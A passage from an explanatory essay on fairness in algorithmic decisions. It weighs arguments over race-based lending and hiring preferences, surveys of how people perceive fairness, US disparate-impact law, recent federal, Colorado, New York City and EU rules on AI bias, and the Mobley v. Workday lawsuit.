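So accuracy is a reason to use race as well as sex, and anyone who accepts using only one needs a further reason. Hellman suggests one. People who were abused as children may be more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for this reason makes no factual mistake, but it uses one injustice against them to justify treating them worse again. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. If Black applicants' higher default rate comes from past discrimination, a lender who uses that rate against them also compounds an injustice.

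The duty not to compound injustice explains why race differs from an arbitrary trait, but it does not require the parole board to release everyone who suffered abuse, since future victims also have a claim to protection. The duty also applies to income, education and almost everything else a lender looks at, so if it were absolute, the bank could hardly assess anyone. It has to be one consideration among several, and people will disagree about how much it counts.

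### Whether favouring a disadvantaged group is just

In the loan example, the bank could have two different reasons for moving 70 loans to Black applicants. One is that it thinks its scores are wrong, perhaps because lenders recorded late payments more strictly for Black borrowers. Lending to the Black applicants in the 20 percent band would then be an attempt to correct an error rather than a favour.

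If the scores are right, the bank is favouring Black applicants and needs a moral reason to do so. Supporters can say that the higher risk results from injustice. A family that was refused mortgages for generations has less wealth to fall back on when someone loses a job. Supporters can argue that a uniform cutoff puts that family's children at a disadvantage again and preserves the effects of past unequal treatment. A loan now may also build wealth that lowers the risk for the next generation.

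Opponents can answer that the 63 white applicants who lose loans they would have repaid did not cause that history, and some may be poorer than the Black applicants who replace them. Race is also an imprecise measure of who suffered. The policy helps Black applicants just below the old cutoff but does nothing for those in the 50 percent band, who may have suffered most. And if 14 of the 70 new borrowers default, the bank has harmed some of the people it meant to help.

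Both sides face a dilemma that Green takes from the legal scholar Martha Minow. Treating everyone the same can preserve the effects of past differences, but special treatment can stigmatise its recipients. Green and Hedden both look for ways around this, such as better schools or reparations, which would spread the burden across society instead of placing it on 70 applicants. But Hedden notes that reparations may be politically impossible. Someone who rejects preferences because better remedies exist still has to say what should happen if nobody adopts them.

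None of this justifies the small preference for Black names that some recent language models showed in hiring audits. The case for compensation depends on someone having chosen a group, a reason and an amount, and being able to defend them to the people who lose out. Nobody seems to have chosen the models' preference, and employers may not know it exists.

### What people choose in surveys

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked online workers to choose between pairs of algorithms that made different mistakes about the same people, then worked out which mathematical measure of fairness best fitted each person's choices. Statistical parity was the best fit for most people, both in a scenario about predicting crime and in one about skin cancer. The result held when the researchers explained the alternatives and made them easier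 to compare.

Specialists usually reject this measure for predictions because even a perfect test for skin cancer violates it if the disease is more common in one group. The participants may have overlooked this, or they may have cared more about equal outcomes than specialists do, and their choices don't show which.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked people how a lender should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The options were to split it equally, give it all to the applicant more likely to repay, or divide it in proportion to their repayment rates. People tended to prefer the proportional split. The researchers call this "calibrated fairness", but Hedden defends a different kind of calibration, which does not concern how to divide money. When the researchers stated the applicants' race, the answers gave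 some support to affirmative action. Most lenders, however, have to approve or refuse each application, so they could not use the proportional split.

*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) is the survey closest to the COMPAS dispute. It asked 502 online workers to compare two models for bail decisions. Each model equalised one property between Black and white defendants and left another unequal. More people preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy than the reverse, but in every comparison a substantial minority strongly favoured the other side. Even when most people considered a model fair, they did not agree that it was better than a human judge.

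In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked people which facts about a defendant a bail program could fairly use. The answers varied with people's political views and with whether they had personal experience of bail. The study covered only the information a program uses, so it does not show that liberals and conservatives would choose different fairness measures.

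The volunteers in these studies were mostly people who do small paid tasks online, and they had nothing at stake. A larger and more representative survey could fix the first problem, but it would not show that the most popular measure was right, because a majority can prefer a rule whose errors mostly harm a minority. Even if 60 percent of the public favoured the single cutoff, the Black applicant whom the bank refused would still be entitled to a reason other than the rule's popularity. Surveys can help a government choose a rule that people will accept, and can reveal objections that experts have missed.

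## How laws and governments define bias in AI

US law defines two kinds of racial discrimination, and an employer that tries to correct one can commit the other. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one racial group more without adequate justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids both.

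The second definition comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. White applicants met these requirements far more often than Black applicants, and the company could not show that either requirement predicted how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII also bans practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and Congress wrote this into the statute in 1991. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a racial difference. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and necessary to the business. An employer that succeeds still loses if it refused an alternative that would have met its needs as well and caused a smaller racial difference.

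A hiring model that lowers a candidate's rating because of a Black name treats the candidate differently because of race. But the candidate usually has to prove that the employer intended this, and an employer may not know that its software reacts to names. A disparate impact claim requires no proof of intent, so it is especially important in cases about software. The law protects white applicants too. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. The small preference for Black names in recent hiring audits therefore raises the same legal question as a preference for white names.

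### The four-fifths ratio

Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for disparate impact in 1978. It compares the share of each group that an employer selects:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

A ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose hiring software advances 120 of 300 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the ratio is 0.75. If the software had advanced 32 Black applicants, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the employer would have passed, but statistical parity, which means equal selection rates, would have required 40.

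With so few applicants, a difference this large could arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so a court might want stronger evidence. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Courts therefore often consider statistical significance as well as the ratio.

The four-fifths test also allows differences that an audit of names would detect. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, but its callback rates for white and Black names, about 40 and 43 percent, give a ratio of 0.93. None of the 14 would fail the test because of names alone. Under the ban on disparate treatment, however, someone an employer rejected because of race has a claim even if the group's average is unaffected.

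### Ricci v. DeStefano and adjusting a model by race

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 54 percent of the white pass rate. The ten people with the best chance of immediate promotion were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over disparate impact. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

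The majority held that New Haven had committed disparate treatment because it discarded the results based on the race of the people who had done well. To justify this, an employer needs "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low ratio was not enough, and the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not related to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact.

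The Court did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. The line between before and after is harder to draw for a model, which a developer may train, test and adjust dozens of times before anyone uses it. Suppose the developer of the hiring software finds the ratio of 0.75 during testing. If the cause is a bad label, such as ratings by prejudiced managers, the developer can train the model on measured job performance instead. This is the safest correction, because every applicant is judged by the same improved rule and nobody loses a result they already earned.

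Removing a model's representation of race, as Karvonen and Marks did, is probably defensible too. The developer uses race data to find what to remove, but the finished model processes every applicant the same way. Reweighting past cases by race is riskier, because an opponent can argue that the developer chose the weights to produce a racial result. The most direct correction is to add points to Black applicants' scores or lower the cutoff for those applicants. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly barred employers from doing either with "employment related tests", a term that could well cover a hiring model's score.

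In the *Ricci* case, Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority but warned that it had only postponed the larger question of whether laws against disparate impact violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. They might do so if they push employers to take account of race. The federal government made a version of this argument against a state AI law in 2026.

### Federal orders since 2025

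In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He argued in the order that such liability all but forces businesses to balance their workforces by race. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

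Under this policy, the federal government counts a model as biased if it sets a lower cutoff for Black applicants, but not if it is neutral and has a ratio of 0.75. But a president cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still forbids disparate impact in employment, and applicants can still sue.

A second order, from July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It describes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a problem, and its examples include an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers and Vikings. A generator that drew racially diverse Nazis would count as biased under this order, but one that drew every surgeon as white might not, unless someone could show that this was untruthful.

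Under the order, developers must not deliberately build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The requirement is therefore partly about disclosure. The order also lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it associates with ideological distortion. That could conflict with its requirement that models be truthful, because an accurate account of the biased health score has to describe a racial disparity that nobody intended. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into contracts, obtain basic documents about each model, and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance gives no numerical test of neutrality, so agencies and vendors still have to decide what counts as a neutral answer to a disputed question.

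In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned in a proposed policy statement that companies might deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government has no right to make itself "the arbiter of truth".

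The warning also makes sense only if the unaltered output is the accurate one, and that depends on what the output is supposed to measure. When the makers of the health score changed the label it was trained to predict, the score became worse at predicting costs and better at predicting illness.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" people because of race or another protected trait, so it covered both older definitions. It required developers, and companies that used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to assess each system's likely effects and check every year that it was not discriminating.

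The law made exceptions for companies that used a system solely to test themselves for discrimination, or solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's AI law. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit, its first intervention against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. It also argued that the law "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build and use models, according to the complaint quoted in Proskauer's *Federal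 Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

That argument is partly right. A company cannot check for disparate impact without comparing results by race, and the surest way to close a gap is often to treat people differently by race. But a developer who compares results by race and then replaces a bad label is not using race to decide who gets a job. The department also described the diversity exception more broadly than the legislature wrote it. Expanding a pool means inviting more people to apply, which does not by itself give anyone a better score.

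A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's original AI law on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The order was not a final ruling on whether the law was constitutional. The governor signed a replacement on May 14, before the original law was due to take effect on June 30, so Colorado never enforced the original law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

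The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. It does not define algorithmic discrimination or require companies to prevent it. Instead, companies must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, a company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct false data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a review by a trained human who "does not default to the system output". Existing law still forbids discrimination, and a company cannot use the software as an excuse.

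These rights help a person whose file contains a mistake much more than they help someone rejected by an accurate but biased model, because the right to correct data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A reviewer looking at one file also cannot see a racial pattern across thousands of decisions, and participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed biased advice even though they were free to ignore it.

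Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of any duties.

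### New York City and the European Union

New York City requires employers to measure the impact of automated hiring tools but does not tell them what to do about the results. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars an employer from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. For each sex, race and combination of the two, the auditor calculates the impact ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, a group's selection rate is the share of its members who score above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

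The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the tool, although the published ratio may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit under other laws. Employers can also avoid an audit by deciding that their software plays too small a part in their decisions for the law to cover it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but few employers have had reason to fear them. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller found that the city had checked 32 companies and identified one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 at the same companies.

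Checking an AI system for racial bias requires data on race, but European Union privacy law generally forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and welfare. A developer may use such data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias and when other data, including artificial data, would not work. The developer must restrict access to the data, not share the data with other organisations, and delete the data once the bias is corrected.

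The Act requires developers to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not choose a fairness measure. EU law prohibits both direct racial discrimination and neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. The Act also covers feedback loops like the one in the predictive policing studies. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that its biased outputs will become future inputs.

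These duties were to apply from August 2026, but negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The European Commission had also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems.

The table shows how the rules apply to the hiring software with a ratio of 0.75, before and after a developer closes the gap by adding points to Black applicants' scores.

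| Rule | Neutral model, ratio of 0.75 | Points added for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Evidence of disparate impact, but lawful if job related and no better alternative exists | Disparate treatment |
| April 2025 federal order | Low priority for enforcement | Discrimination |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | Company must take reasonable care to prevent it if the impact is unlawful | Also covered if unlawful, since the exception is only for expanding a pool |
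| Colorado's new law (from January 2027) | Notice and review, with discrimination left to existing law | Same |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer publishes the ratio and may keep using the tool | Ratio improves, and the audit need not reveal why |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties postponed) | Developer must look for the gap and reduce it if it could lead to unlawful discrimination | Race data allowed for correcting bias, but discrimination law decides whether the preference is legal |

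The version of the software that most clearly violates Title VII would score best in the New York audit. An employer that tried to improve its published ratio could therefore expose itself to a lawsuit.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main US test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports that he says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

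Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley needed a legal basis for holding a software company responsible. Title VII also applies to employment agencies and to an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose and let the disparate-impact claims continue. The lawsuit therefore depends on disparate-impact liability, which the federal government has told its agencies to stop enforcing.

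In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 Workday tried to remove claims under California law. Lin refused because the company's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that a disability claim also remained in the case. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it occurred.

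The applicants now want to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as nationwide class actions. On November 10, 2026, Workday filed its opposition and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The lawsuit concerns three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications match them, and find past applicants for new jobs. Two companies built these features with different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to examine the decisions job by job.

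It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The applicants' own expert, it says, had no data on age and declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. Applicants also reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, and their experiences would look similar whether or not the software was biased. A better test would compare how often similarly qualified Black and white applicants advanced, and check whether the gap was larger at employers that used the features. The lack of evidence about scoring is a more serious problem for the applicants, but they could hardly have collected it themselves, since applicants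 usually cannot tell which features an employer has switched on. Colorado's new law would at least require employers to tell applicants when such software influences a decision.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Lin will hear both of the company's November requests on March 9, 2027, at a hearing on whether the applicants can sue together. Even if the applicants win, that hearing won't decide whether the software is biased.
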